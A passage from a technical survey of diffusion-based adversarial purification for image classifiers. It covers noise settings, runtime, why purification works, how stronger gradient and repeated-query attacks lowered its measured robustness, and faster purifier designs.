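Here ε_a is the attacker's perturbation and γ is half the integral of β from 0 to t*. C_δ grows with the number of colour values and with the probability with which the bound must hold, and C_s reflects the largest score the network produces. With no purification, γ is zero and only the perturbation term remains. The other two terms grow with t*, which is the formal argument against adding too much noise.

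This upper bound is loose, and it can grow even when the true distance does not. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 and 95% certainty, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the middle term alone is about 14. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports a measured total distance of 3.6 with a similar purifier. The bound therefore helps little in choosing t*, which developers choose by experiment.

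*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that there must be enough noise to remove the perturbation, but not so much that it removes the content of the picture. In tests by Nie and colleagues, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised accuracy under the attack designed for purifiers from 77.43% to 81.40%.

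The best t* depends on the attack and the task. Nie and colleagues mostly used 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet, but went up to 0.5 for portraits, where the attack budget was 16/255. Raising t* from 0.4 to 0.5 on the portraits hardly affected the glasses classifier, but the smile classifier lost about two points of clean accuracy, presumably because a smile is a finer detail. An operator has to choose t* before knowing how strong an attack will be. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) cites the variation in the best t* between attacks as one reason why diffusion purifiers leave some of the perturbation behind.

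### What purification does to ordinary inputs

A purifier also alters inputs that nobody has attacked. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) compares ImageNet pictures before and after DiffPure and reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.5 decibels. That is a typical error of about 14 colour levels, more than three times the limit of 4/255 usually set for attacks on ImageNet. The paper's own purifier, which does not use diffusion, reached 34.8 decibels, or about five levels.

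The classifier tolerates most of these changes on standard test pictures, which closely resemble the purifier's training data. Chen and Lu argue that clean accuracy on such pictures doesn't show how poorly purification can handle unusual ones. Developers usually train classifiers on pictures with altered colours and angles so that they can handle variety, but avoid this for diffusion models, which would then generate unnatural pictures. The purifier therefore moves an unusual picture towards the nearest training data and may remove what the classifier would have recognised. Nie and colleagues likewise name sensitivity to colour as one of DiffPure's two main limitations.

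The same mechanism could matter more in forecasting. A purifier trained mostly on normal traffic or weather might smooth away readings of a real jam or storm, which are the most important ones for a forecast.

### Why it is slow

The other limitation that Nie and colleagues identify is how long purification takes. The noise is added in a single calculation, but each reverse step starts from the picture that the previous step produced. With a step size of 0.001, a diffusion time of 0.1 requires about 100 network evaluations in sequence. A second processor can clean another picture at the same time, but it cannot run the first picture's steps in parallel. Nie and colleagues chose this step size after finding that steps ten times smaller barely changed robust accuracy.

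They timed the whole system, purifier and classifier together, on one Nvidia V100 processor. The figures are seconds per picture.

| Pictures and classifier | No purifier | t* = 0.05 | t* = 0.1 | t* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.055 | 5.12 | 10.56 | 15.36 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.062 | 5.58 | 11.13 | 17.14 |

At the main settings, inference with the purifier took 190 times as long as without it on CIFAR-10 and 276 times as long on ImageNet. The time grows in proportion to t*, so protecting a service against larger perturbations makes its responses slower.

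Each reverse step took about a tenth of a second on both datasets, although the ImageNet purifier works on pictures with 64 times as many pixels. For the small pictures, much of that time was probably spent on fixed overhead rather than arithmetic. Better software or hardware can reduce this overhead without changing the method. On a newer Nvidia processor, the H100, Nguyen and colleagues measured DiffPure at 4.13 seconds per ImageNet picture with 100 steps, compared with 11.13 seconds in the earlier test.

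Nie and colleagues called their method "inapplicable to the real-time tasks" and suggested faster sampling to fix this. They were clearly right about driving, because even 4.13 seconds is 138 times the 30-millisecond limit. But a purifier for road-sensor readings would finish well within the five minutes between readings even if it took as long as the slowest entry in the table.

### Why it works at all

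The most intuitive explanation is projection. Natural pictures make up a tiny part of all possible pictures, an attack pushes an input slightly outside that part, and the purifier brings it back. *TARO* expresses this as a search for the picture x that minimises

‖x − x_adv‖² / (2σ²) + λR(x)

where x_adv is the attacked input, σ the assumed size of the corruption, R(x) a penalty for improbable pictures and λ the weight of that penalty. The first term keeps the answer close to the input and the second makes it look natural. Nguyen and colleagues add that probable pictures are less likely to be adversarial examples.

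Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked pictures further from the clean originals. On CIFAR-10, the overall distance from the original rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any colour value rose from 8 levels to about 81. The pictures also became less similar to the originals on a measure of visual structure. The same happened on ImageNet, with other attacks, and when the input contained random noise instead of an attack.

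Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They made small random changes to a picture and recorded how each part of the purified output responded. Many parts shifted in the same direction whether the change had made them lighter or darker, and fewer parts showed no effect. The purifiers turned the changes into shifts in a common direction more often than they undid them.

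These findings are evidence against exact restoration, but a weaker form of projection is still possible. A purifier could turn an attacked picture of a cat into a slightly different natural picture of a cat, which the classifier would still label correctly. Liu and Wei found that purification made attacked pictures, as a group, more like clean ones. But the purifiers that did this best were not consistently the most robust, so likeness to natural pictures cannot fully explain robustness.

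Much of the protection comes from randomness. Nie and colleagues found early evidence of this when they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one. Robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly, though later tests put the 70.64% figure much lower. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) then tested the role of randomness directly in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, using two purifiers on CIFAR-10. One used random numbers in both the forward and the reverse process, and the other only in the forward process. The researchers gave the attacker the actual random numbers.

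When the attacker knew only the random numbers used in the forward process, the fully random purifier kept much of its robustness, while the purifier that was random only in the forward process lost nearly all of it. If purification worked simply by masking perturbations with forward noise, the two should have been about equally robust to this attack. The fully random purifier lost most of its robustness once the attacker also knew the random numbers used in the reverse process.

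Randomness helps because an attacker who doesn't know the random numbers can only average the gradient over many possible purifications, and that average is a poor guide to the one the service will actually run. Liu and Wei found a correlation of 0.17 between the averaged attack and the best attack on a particular purification. When they fixed the random numbers and let the attacker use them, robust accuracy under a standard gradient attack fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10. A similar test on ImageNet reduced it from 63.7% to 29.5%. Outsiders will rarely know the random numbers unless they can predict the generator's seed, so the experiment is better evidence of why randomness helps than of the danger in practice.

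Liu and Wei propose that compression explains the remaining robustness. They purified many slightly altered versions of one picture. With the random numbers fixed, the versions' distance from their centre fell from about 1.0 to 0.24. When the random numbers varied, it rose to 3.3. The random numbers determine where the outputs land, and compression keeps the attacked and clean versions close together there, so a purifier can move pictures away from their originals and still protect them. Liu and Wei estimate that the purifier's own randomness affects the output about 170 times as much as the perturbation does.

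Liu and Wei define the compression rate as the distance between the purified versions of an altered and a clean picture, divided by the distance between the two before purification. At a rate of 0.23, a perturbation of eight levels shrinks to roughly two, which is often too small to change the classifier's answer. For one purifier on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 and then 150 lowered the rate from 0.55 to 0.23 and then 0.20, while robust accuracy with fixed random numbers rose from 0.1% to 23.7% and then 35.3%. They could also predict robustness from the compression rate and the classifier's own sensitivity, without running an attack on the purifier. For three purifiers, they predicted robust accuracies of 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and measured 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%.

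Most of this compression comes from the reverse process, since the forward process shrinks every difference by only about 5% at t* = 0.1. In a simplified case, suppose the data follow a normal distribution with variance σ² in some direction. A step of size h along the score then multiplies any difference in that direction by 1 − h/σ². With h = 0.01, the factor is 0.99 if the variance is 1 and 0.5 if it is 0.02. The reverse process therefore shrinks differences much faster in directions where natural images vary little than in directions where they vary a lot.

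Compression thus keeps part of the projection idea, because the purifier suppresses unnatural changes but lets natural-looking ones through. If an attacker can fool the classifier with a natural-looking change, adding unnatural ones helps little, and the purifier does little to weaken the attack.

If randomness and compression provide the protection, a faster purifier must preserve both. Liu and Wei measured a compression rate of 0.337 for a 20-step sampler on ImageNet, compared with 0.147 for the slower standard method. From these rates, they predict that with fixed random numbers, robust accuracy would be at most 1% for the 20-step sampler and above 40% for the standard method.

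## Whether purification withstands attacks designed against it

An attacker who knows about a purifier has to find an image that still fools the classifier after purification, and for several years researchers searched for such images poorly. Better tests have cut DiffPure's measured robustness by more than a third, and by about three quarters when the attacker is allowed ten attempts. Almost all of this work uses image classifiers, mostly on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

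### Why purifiers are hard to test

Most attacks on an undefended classifier follow a gradient computed in one backward pass. With a purifier in front of the classifier, that pass must also go through every denoising step. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, point out that each step runs a network tens of layers deep, so the gradient must pass through thousands of layers in total. Across that many layers, it can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, and then it no longer indicates a useful change to the input.

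Memory is another obstacle. A backward pass normally needs the intermediate results of every layer, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes, while DiffPure uses about 100 steps. An attacker can reduce memory use by checkpointing, which means saving only the picture after each step and recomputing the steps one at a time during the backward pass. This takes longer but needs far less memory.

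Because the purifier's random numbers change every time, testers also average the gradient over random runs, a technique called expectation over transformation:

g = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(φᵢ(x)), y)

Here φᵢ is the i-th random purification of the input x, f is the classifier, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The attacker purifies N copies of x, each with fresh noise, and follows the mean gradient g. A larger N gives a steadier gradient, but each copy requires another forward and backward pass through the whole purification chain.

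Early testers avoided these demands by approximating the gradient. The crudest method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the purifier normally but usually computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. Liu and Wei say BPDA is based on the assumption that purification brings attacked pictures close to clean ones, which their measurements contradict. The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used for DiffPure, solves a second equation to recover the gradient, but errors in the numerical solver distort the result.

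An approximate gradient sends the attack's search in a partly wrong direction, and every harmful input the search misses is counted as a success for the defence. Lee and Kim measured this effect on DiffPure with WideResNet-28-10, a common classifier. Robust accuracy was 81.45% when the attack used BPDA, 74.38% when it used the adjoint method, and 46.84% when it computed gradients directly through a copy of the purifier with fewer denoising steps.

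A programming default can have the same effect. CLIPure cleans an image in small optimisation steps, and its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.1%. According to *TARO*, the test code had cut the gradient inside the optimisation loop, so the attacker could not calculate how changing the input would alter the cleaning. Robust accuracy was 0% once the gradient was restored.

### Successive tests of DiffPure

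The most computationally intensive of these tests is in *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which used exact gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 random runs per step. Each run has 100 denoising steps, so attacking one picture took 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 network evaluations. The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16.

| Test | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
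|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Shortened purifier | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Exact, with checkpointing | 45.83% |

The attacks also differed, with Nie and colleagues using AutoAttack and the later teams using projected gradient descent with averaging. Lee and Kim compared the two on DiffPure and got 66.06% with AutoAttack and 51.13% with projected gradient descent, so the choice of attack accounts for much of the fall. The classifier matters too. Lee and Kim's figure for the smaller WideResNet-28-10 was 46.84%, about a point above what Li and colleagues later found for the larger network. Each test used only 512 images, so chance could move a result by about two points.

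Li and colleagues then doubled the number of attack steps and, separately, the number of random runs. The result stayed within half a point of 45.83%, so this kind of attack had probably reached its limit. The best adversarially trained classifier in their tests kept 70.72% at the same budget.

On ImageNet the two defences were closer. Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 38.71% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, and 39.11% for the best of three adversarially trained ResNet-50s. DiffPure had the higher clean accuracy, 71.48% compared with 63.86%. Larger adversarially trained networks have since passed 60% robust accuracy.

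Some earlier advice about how to build a purifier did not hold up under the stronger attacks. Nie and colleagues had reported that purification makes an adversarially trained classifier even more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. Under attack, one such classifier kept 69.03% accuracy on its own and 58.24% with a diffusion purifier in front.

Guidance also turned out to weaken the defense. GDMP, a variant of DiffPure, guides the denoising so that the picture stays close to the input. In Lee and Kim's tests, its robust accuracy was 38.44% with the guidance switched off, 24.06% with its usual guidance, and 6.88% with guidance that preserved visual structure. Clean accuracy rose from 87.70% without guidance to 93.75% with the structure-preserving guidance. Guidance preserves more of a clean picture's content, but also more of an attacker's changes.

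Extra computation improved robustness only modestly. Lee and Kim designed a purifier that cleans each picture eight times in a row with varying amounts of noise, and combines ten such runs. With the larger classifier, its accuracy under attack was 56.88%, 5.75 points higher than DiffPure's. Each run takes 470 denoising steps, so ten runs take 4,700, which is 47 times as many as DiffPure uses.

### Attackers who can try again

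All these figures count a picture as safe if the classifier labels it correctly after one purification. But the purifier uses new random numbers each time, so an attacker who fails once may succeed by submitting the same picture again. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) explains that if each purification fails with probability p, the defence survives M attempts with probability (1 − p)^M. If p is 10%, the defence survives one attempt 90% of the time, but ten attempts only about 35% of the time.

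If an attacker needs only one success, as in logging in to someone else's account, one bad purification is enough. A login system can at least block a user after several failures, but filters for spam or phishing often keep no record of earlier attempts, so the sender can retry indefinitely. An adversarially trained classifier doesn't have this weakness, because it normally gives the same answer to the same picture.

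Wang and colleagues therefore purified each attacked picture ten times. They reported average robustness, the share of all purifications that led to a correct classification, and worst-case robustness, the share of pictures classified correctly all ten times. With WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had an average robustness of 42.54% and a worst-case robustness of 22.66%.

Worst-case robustness should be compared with worst-case accuracy on unattacked pictures. Without any attack, DiffPure averaged 90.98% accuracy, but only 76.56% of pictures were classified correctly after each of ten purifications. DiffPure's mistakes on unattacked pictures therefore account for about 14 points of the gap between average clean accuracy and worst-case robustness. In practice, a user who uploads the same picture twice may get two different labels.

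Worst-case counting also makes purification look worse as an addition to adversarial training. One adversarially trained classifier had 60.0% robust accuracy alone. Wang and colleagues measured its robust accuracy with DiffPure in front at about 52% to 54% on average, depending on the attack, and about 35% in the worst case.

The same paper proposes a better attack. Different purifications of one picture may have different weak points, so their gradients can point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged. Wang and colleagues estimate which purifications share a weakness and give those more weight. They also send one combined gradient back through the purifier instead of one for each run, which cuts the time by about 90%. On DiffPure, this attack lowered average accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% under ordinary projected gradient descent. It came close to its best result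 after about 20 steps.

### Exact gradients and majority votes

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in *DiffBreak* even in test code whose gradients were supposedly exact. Rounding could make the backward pass evaluate the diffusion network at slightly different timesteps from the forward pass. Many tests averaged the gradient over too few random runs to give a reliable estimate. For guided purifiers, the code left the input's effect on the guidance out of the gradient.

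That last fault had hidden most of GDMP's weakness. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GDMP had a higher worst-case robustness than DiffPure, 27.54% against 22.66%. With corrected code and an ordinary AutoAttack, GDMP fell to 7.03% and DiffPure to 17.19%. MimicDiffusion fell further, from a reported robust accuracy of 92.67% to a worst-case robustness of 2.73% over 128 purifications. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so the old code gave the attacker almost no useful gradient.

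Kassis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such failures. Projection arguments rely on the diffusion network pulling every input towards natural pictures. But the network is a trained model with errors, and an attacker with an exact gradient can exploit them at each denoising step to make the purifier produce a picture that fools the classifier. Their theorem establishes that the gradient works through the purifier in this way, but not how far an attacker can push the output, so the case against purification still depends on the measurements.

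They propose fixing this with a majority vote, which purifies K copies of the input, classifies each and returns the most common label. If each purification of a picture fails 30% of the time, ten separate purifications all succeed only 3% of the time. A vote among ten copies fails at most 15% of the time, because it can fail only when at least half the copies are wrong. If each purification fails 70% of the time and the wrong answers agree, the vote usually fails too.

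The corrected attack gave these results on 256 pictures per dataset. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Purifier, pictures and classifier | Copies | Worst-case robustness | Robust accuracy with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 10 | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 8 | 12.11% | 29.69% |
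| DiffPure, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 8 | 21.09% | 32.81% |

The majority vote more than doubles DiffPure's score on CIFAR-10, but 39.45% is still below the 45.83% that Li and colleagues measured for single purifications under a different attack. The vote mainly helps by removing most of the attacker's advantage from retrying. With ten copies, some of that advantage remains because the attacker can resubmit to the vote as well. In the example with a 30% failure rate, a picture would survive ten submissions to a ten-copy vote only about 20% of the time. A vote among 128 copies would almost never misclassify that picture, but every extra copy adds another full purification to each request.

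Researchers still disagree about whether testing purifiers requires specially designed attacks. Kang and colleagues added an objective that pushes the partly cleaned images off course at several denoising steps, which lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points compared with earlier attacks. Kassis and colleagues reran the attack with corrected gradients and found that it was no stronger than the standard attack on DiffPure, and 9.4 points weaker on ImageNet with DeiT-S. The selective weighting from *DiffHammer* changed DiffPure's majority-vote result by only three images, but it reduced worst-case robustness from 17.19% to 10.16%, a difference of 18 images. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to chance, but the true worst case may well be lower than 17.19%.

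### Smooth changes that purification leaves in place

Ordinary attacks alter each pixel separately, producing fine-grained changes that the purifier's noise partly masks. Kassis and colleagues adapted a watermark-removal method to make smooth changes across neighbouring pixels instead. These low-frequency changes look more like natural variation, which purifiers tend to let through.

DiffPure kept 3.13% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the larger classifier and 2.73% with the smaller one, even with a majority vote among 128 copies. GDMP kept at most 0.39%. On ImageNet, with votes among eight copies, none of the six combinations of purifier and classifier kept more than 0.39%.

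These figures are not directly comparable with the 39.45% from the earlier test, because the low-frequency attack has no ε limit. It may change any colour value by any amount as long as LPIPS, a score that uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look, stays below 0.05. Kassis and colleagues took this threshold from earlier work, which found that changes below it are hard to notice. A defender can fairly object that DiffPure's developers tuned it for a different limit, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within 8/255 if neither people nor software notice the change.

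Adversarial training did no better against the low-frequency attack. An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, which Kassis and colleagues list alongside DiffPure, kept 0.78% accuracy. The attack is therefore a reason to doubt both defences, but not to prefer adversarial training to purification.

### How much the attacker needs to know and spend

All of these attacks assume that the attacker has the classifier, the purifier and the full code. They also take a lot of computation. Nie and colleagues timed DiffPure at about a tenth of a second per denoising step, so running 400,000 steps in sequence would take about 11 hours for one picture, excluding the backward passes. Running the copies in parallel on a newer processor would shorten this considerably.

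Attacks that need less computation already cause most of the damage. If the purifier takes 100 steps, 20 rounds of the attack by Wang and colleagues with ten copies need about 20,000 forward network evaluations, a twentieth of the larger figure of about 400,000. Speeding up the purifier also reduces the computation needed to attack it. Li and colleagues note that with only five denoising steps, their test takes about as much computation as AutoAttack. They also warn against adding steps just to burden the attacker, because someone willing to use the extra computation can still break the defense.

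Attackers who can only query the model do much worse against purification. Li and colleagues tested three such attacks on photographs of house numbers, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The undefended classifier kept 9% to 17% accuracy, the strongest adversarially trained classifier kept 67% to 80%, and DiffPure kept 92% to 93%, barely below its clean accuracy of 93.93%. The randomness in DiffPure's answers presumably makes it hard for an attacker to learn from small differences between queries.

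This is the best evidence in favour of purification for a service that keeps its models private, but it doesn't cover attacks built on a defended substitute model. Li and colleagues also tried adversarial examples built on a substitute with no defence, and DiffPure kept 91.49%. Fenaux and colleagues found that such tests understate the danger. Operators often use published diffusion models as purifiers, so an attacker could build a close copy of the defence.

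Kassis and colleagues suggest making the purifier harder to copy by giving it random behaviour that outsiders cannot reproduce. They add that such a scheme must do more than hide the gradient, and they have not tested one. Other researchers look for guarantees that no change within a small limit can alter the answer. Kassis and colleagues did not test these certified methods because the methods need thousands of purified samples per input and cover only small changes.

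### Purifiers trained or tuned to resist attack

Li and colleagues build their purifier, ADBM, by taking an ordinary diffusion model like DiffPure's and training it further to turn noised attacked pictures into clean ones. The classifier stays fixed, and the extra training takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training. In their tests, each attack had a limit on the largest change to any colour value (8/255), the sum of the absolute changes (12) or the square root of the sum of their squares (1). The adversarially trained classifier was trained only on attacks with the first kind of limit.

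| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Limit on largest change | Limit on sum | Limit on overall size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure, five steps | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM, five steps | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

ADBM improves on DiffPure by a few points on every attack. Adversarial training does far better than purification on the attack it was trained for, but far worse on the other two, which supports the claim that purification generalises better to unexpected attacks. The comparison somewhat favours purification, since developers can train a classifier on several kinds of attack at once. It also covers only one purification per picture, so it leaves out the risk from repeated attempts.

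TARO reports much higher figures. Instead of adding noise once and removing it, TARO adjusts the picture in about 20 small steps. At each step, the diffusion model cleans a lightly noised copy, giving u_f, and a heavily noised copy, giving u_c. The heavily noised copy loses more of the attack but also more detail. TARO then moves the picture towards

u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

where γ controls how much detail returns. With γ = 1 the target is simply the lightly noised version. The main experiments used 1.4, which exaggerates the difference between the two.

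On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, *TARO* reports 88.27% robust accuracy at 8/255, well above any adversarially trained classifier. But that attack ran for only 20 steps and approximated the gradient through the cleaning process. Robust accuracy fell to 71.09%, on a test set of 128 images, when the gradient was computed through all the cleaning steps. The main test also used 20 random runs in the defence, so its result does not show how well a single, less compute-intensive purification would protect the classifier.

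A hybrid version, TARO-2-AA, was more robust. It adds a second network trained on adversarial perturbations, and it kept 87.50% accuracy under the test with full gradients. Against the low-frequency attack it kept 90.10%, while a DiffPure variant fell to 0%. This is the main evidence that a purifier can resist smooth changes, but it comes from 64 images in three trials run by the team that designed the defence. CLIPure and MimicDiffusion had also reported figures above 90%, which fell when other researchers corrected the gradients. *TARO* gives no low-frequency result for the plain version. The hybrid also loses part of purification's original appeal, because its second network has to learn from examples of attacks.

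## Faster purification

DiffPure takes seconds per picture because it runs a large network about 100 times in a row. Developers can shorten this by taking fewer steps, reducing the computation in each step, or both. The fastest purifiers now clean a picture in a tenth of a second or less, and their developers usually report robustness at least as good as DiffPure's. If both claims hold, the time purification takes is a much weaker objection to using it. The time savings are real but hard to compare, and the robustness figures come from tests of very unequal strength. All the results below are for image classifiers or face recognition.

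### Taking fewer steps

A sampler is the rule that takes a purifier from one noise level to the next. Larger steps need fewer network evaluations but follow the path back to a clean picture less accurately. Li and colleagues, who developed ADBM, found that cutting the number of reverse steps hurt robustness with one sampler and barely affected it with another. On CIFAR-10, they reported robust accuracy for DiffPure of 45.83% with 100 steps and 42.2% with five. That is a small loss for a twentieth of the steps, and some of it may be chance because the test used only a few hundred pictures.

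Liu and Wei predicted a much worse result for a 20-step sampler on ImageNet, but they assumed the attacker knew the random numbers. A short sampler may therefore depend more on the attacker not knowing them.

NADD, the purifier that Nguyen and colleagues developed, takes 29 steps. It uses a newer diffusion design, EDM, whose sampler was built for short runs, and it adds far more noise than DiffPure. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a standard deviation of 16 on a colour scale from −1 to 1, roughly 47 times DiffPure's relative to the picture. Nothing recognisable survives that, so NADD has to bring the input back in during denoising. Each corrected step amounts to

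x ← (1 − w) · x_d + w · (x_in + u)

where x_d is the result of an ordinary denoising step, x_in the picture the service received, w a weight between 0 and 1, and u a random shift. The length of u must fall between a minimum and a maximum, so the target lies in a ring around the input. The idea is to stay close enough to keep the content but far enough away to avoid rebuilding the attack.

The published settings suggest that the ring matters less than its name implies. On CIFAR-10, the shift has a length of at most 1 across 3,072 colour values, which moves each by only a few levels, and w stays above 0.85 while the correction runs. The target is therefore almost identical to the attacked picture, so the last steps, which run without correction, must remove most of the perturbation. An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues supports this. When they let the correction run to the end, robust accuracy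 fell to nearly zero because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation.

They also add fresh noise during the reverse process. Adding more noise raised robustness to attacks that limit the largest change, but lowered accuracy on clean inputs. This fits the earlier evidence that much of a purifier's protection comes from randomness.

On one H100 GPU, NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image and DiffPure takes 4.13 seconds. The time per step is nearly the same, 37 milliseconds for NADD and 41 for DiffPure, so NADD is faster almost entirely because it uses fewer steps.

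### One step in a compressed space

*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) reduces the reverse process to a single network evaluation. Its purifier, OSCP, runs on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image generator that works on a compressed version of each picture. An encoder compresses a 512-by-512-pixel picture from 786,432 colour values to 16,384 numbers. The diffusion network cleans these numbers, and a decoder turns them back into a picture.

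The single step comes from consistency distillation. Developers take a trained diffusion model and teach a copy of it, f, to give the same answer at any two points on the same denoising path:

f(z_t, t) = f(z_s, s)

where z_t and z_s are the compressed picture at noise levels t and s. At the clean end of the path, the right answer is the picture itself. Every noisier point must therefore lead to that picture too, and one evaluation can replace the whole chain.

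This creates a problem for purification. With almost no noise, f returns its input, so an attacked picture would come back with its perturbation intact. Lei and colleagues avoid the conflict by treating the perturbation as part of the noise during training:

z*_t = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (ε + δ)

Here z is the compressed clean picture, ε is Gaussian noise, and δ is a perturbation that fools a ResNet-50 classifier. The factor ᾱ_t falls from about 1 to about 0 as noise increases. When there is no noise, δ also disappears, leaving only z. Finding δ takes ten steps of projected gradient descent, so OSCP combines purification with adversarial training, and its developers call it a hybrid. The training is light, taking 20,000 updates on batches of four pictures and changing only small add-on matrices in the network.

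A single large step can lose the shape of an object, so OSCP also gives the network an outline of the input. A fixed edge detector draws this outline, so the attacker has no second trained network to target. Even so, OSCP changes the picture about as much as DiffPure does. Lei and colleagues measured a typical error of about 16 colour levels for both.

*DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) starts from the same image generator and makes two changes. It weights the perturbation differently at each noise level, so that the training path runs from a noised attacked picture to a clean one. It also draws outlines at several levels of blur, with separate detection thresholds for each, and merges them. In the paper's test on ImageNet, robust accuracy was 74.2% without outlines, 74.8% with a single outline and 75.6% with the merged version. The outlines improved picture quality more than robustness.

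### Small purifiers and super-resolution

*LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) replaces the diffusion network with a GAN small enough for a mobile device. It is intended for drones, robots and cars that cannot send every camera frame to a data centre. Training applies the forward-diffusion step twice to a clean picture x₀, with β set to 0.0167 and then to 0.0331, to produce a noisy picture x₁ and a noisier one, x₂. The generator turns x₂ into a clean picture in one pass. Noise is then added to that picture again, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the result from the real x₁. A second term in the loss rewards structural similarity between the two.

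Adding noise twice in training stops the generator from copying its input. In service, an input may already carry a perturbation, so it resembles x₁ more than x₀. LightPure therefore adds noise only once before running the generator. When Khalili and colleagues tried a single noising step in training, robustness fell by more than 50%. The purifier has 45.6 million parameters and takes up 174 megabytes. Its main drawback is that developers must train it separately for each dataset and search for a suitable noise level, whereas DiffPure can use a pretrained diffusion model.

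*PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) defends against attackers who can only send queries. It uses a pool of small networks, called purifiers, that repair each pixel from its surroundings. For every request, the system divides the picture into patches and picks a purifier for each patch at random. Four purifiers and 16 patches give more than four billion combinations. Each patch passes through only one purifier, so a larger pool adds variety without adding computation.

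The randomness interferes with the way such attackers estimate a gradient. They send a picture x and a slightly altered copy, and compare the scores:

G = [f(m₁(x + μu)) − f(m₂(x))] / μ · u

where u is a random direction, μ a small step size, f the score the attacker wants to lower, and m₁ and m₂ the purifiers that happened to process the two queries. If both are the same, the difference shows the slope in direction u. If they differ, their disagreement enters the estimate too, and dividing by a small μ magnifies it. Guo and colleagues report that a single purifier with no randomness kept only 5.1% robust accuracy on ImageNet under a strong query attack. Their analysis also shows a limit to the protection. The estimate is still correct on average across the pool, so randomness slows the attack down, and an attacker with enough queries can continue.

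Super-resolution offers another shortcut, because restoring a blurred picture is easier than generating one from pure noise. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, first blur the input with a small filter, which on ImageNet replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbours. A diffusion model called ResShift then restores the detail in 15 steps. In one of their tests, blurring alone brought robust accuracy to 55.85%, and just converting the attacked pictures to RGB format brought it to 38.25%. Results against attacks this easily disrupted are little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who had planned for it.

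Dai and colleagues argue that their method should beat DiffPure because it uses the whole diffusion process and, by DiffPure's first theorem, clean and attacked pictures become more alike as noise increases. But ResShift also receives the blurred input at every step. Any part of the attack that survives the blur can re-enter through that input, which the theorem does not cover.

They report an average speed-up of 44 times over earlier diffusion defences. Cutting the number of steps from about 100 to 15 accounts for a factor of about seven, so the rest must come from faster steps or from including slower defences in the average.

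### What the published times compare

The table gives the main published figures. All ImageNet accuracies are for a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255. DiffPure's accuracies come from Lee and Kim, and its time comes from the tests of NADD.

| Purifier | Steps | Processor | Picture width | Time per picture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | Nvidia H100 | 256 pixels | 4.13 s | 71.48% | 38.71% | Gradients through a shortened purifier, averaged |
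| NADD | 29 | Nvidia H100 | 256 pixels | 1.08 s | 76.23% | 44.23% | Gradients through the purifier, averaged |
| OSCP | 1 | Nvidia "F40" | 512 pixels | 0.1 s | 77.63% | 74.19% | AutoAttack, apparently on the classifier alone |
| DBLP | One or a few | Not named | Not stated (ImageNet) | 0.2 s | 78.2% | 75.6% | 100-step PGD, gradient path not stated |
| LightPure | 1 | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | 32 pixels | 0.2 s, with classifier | About 90% (CIFAR-10) | Over 80% (average of two datasets) | Grey-box |

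The times in these rows are not directly comparable. LightPure and DBLP have the same time, but LightPure runs on a small board with 8 gigabytes of memory and cleans pictures with a 64th as many pixels as those in the NADD test. The processor name listed for OSCP is probably a misprint for Nvidia's A40 or L40. Lei and colleagues also list 0.05 seconds for pictures 256 pixels wide and 0.5 seconds for 1,024, which is how long the method would take if someone trained it for those sizes.

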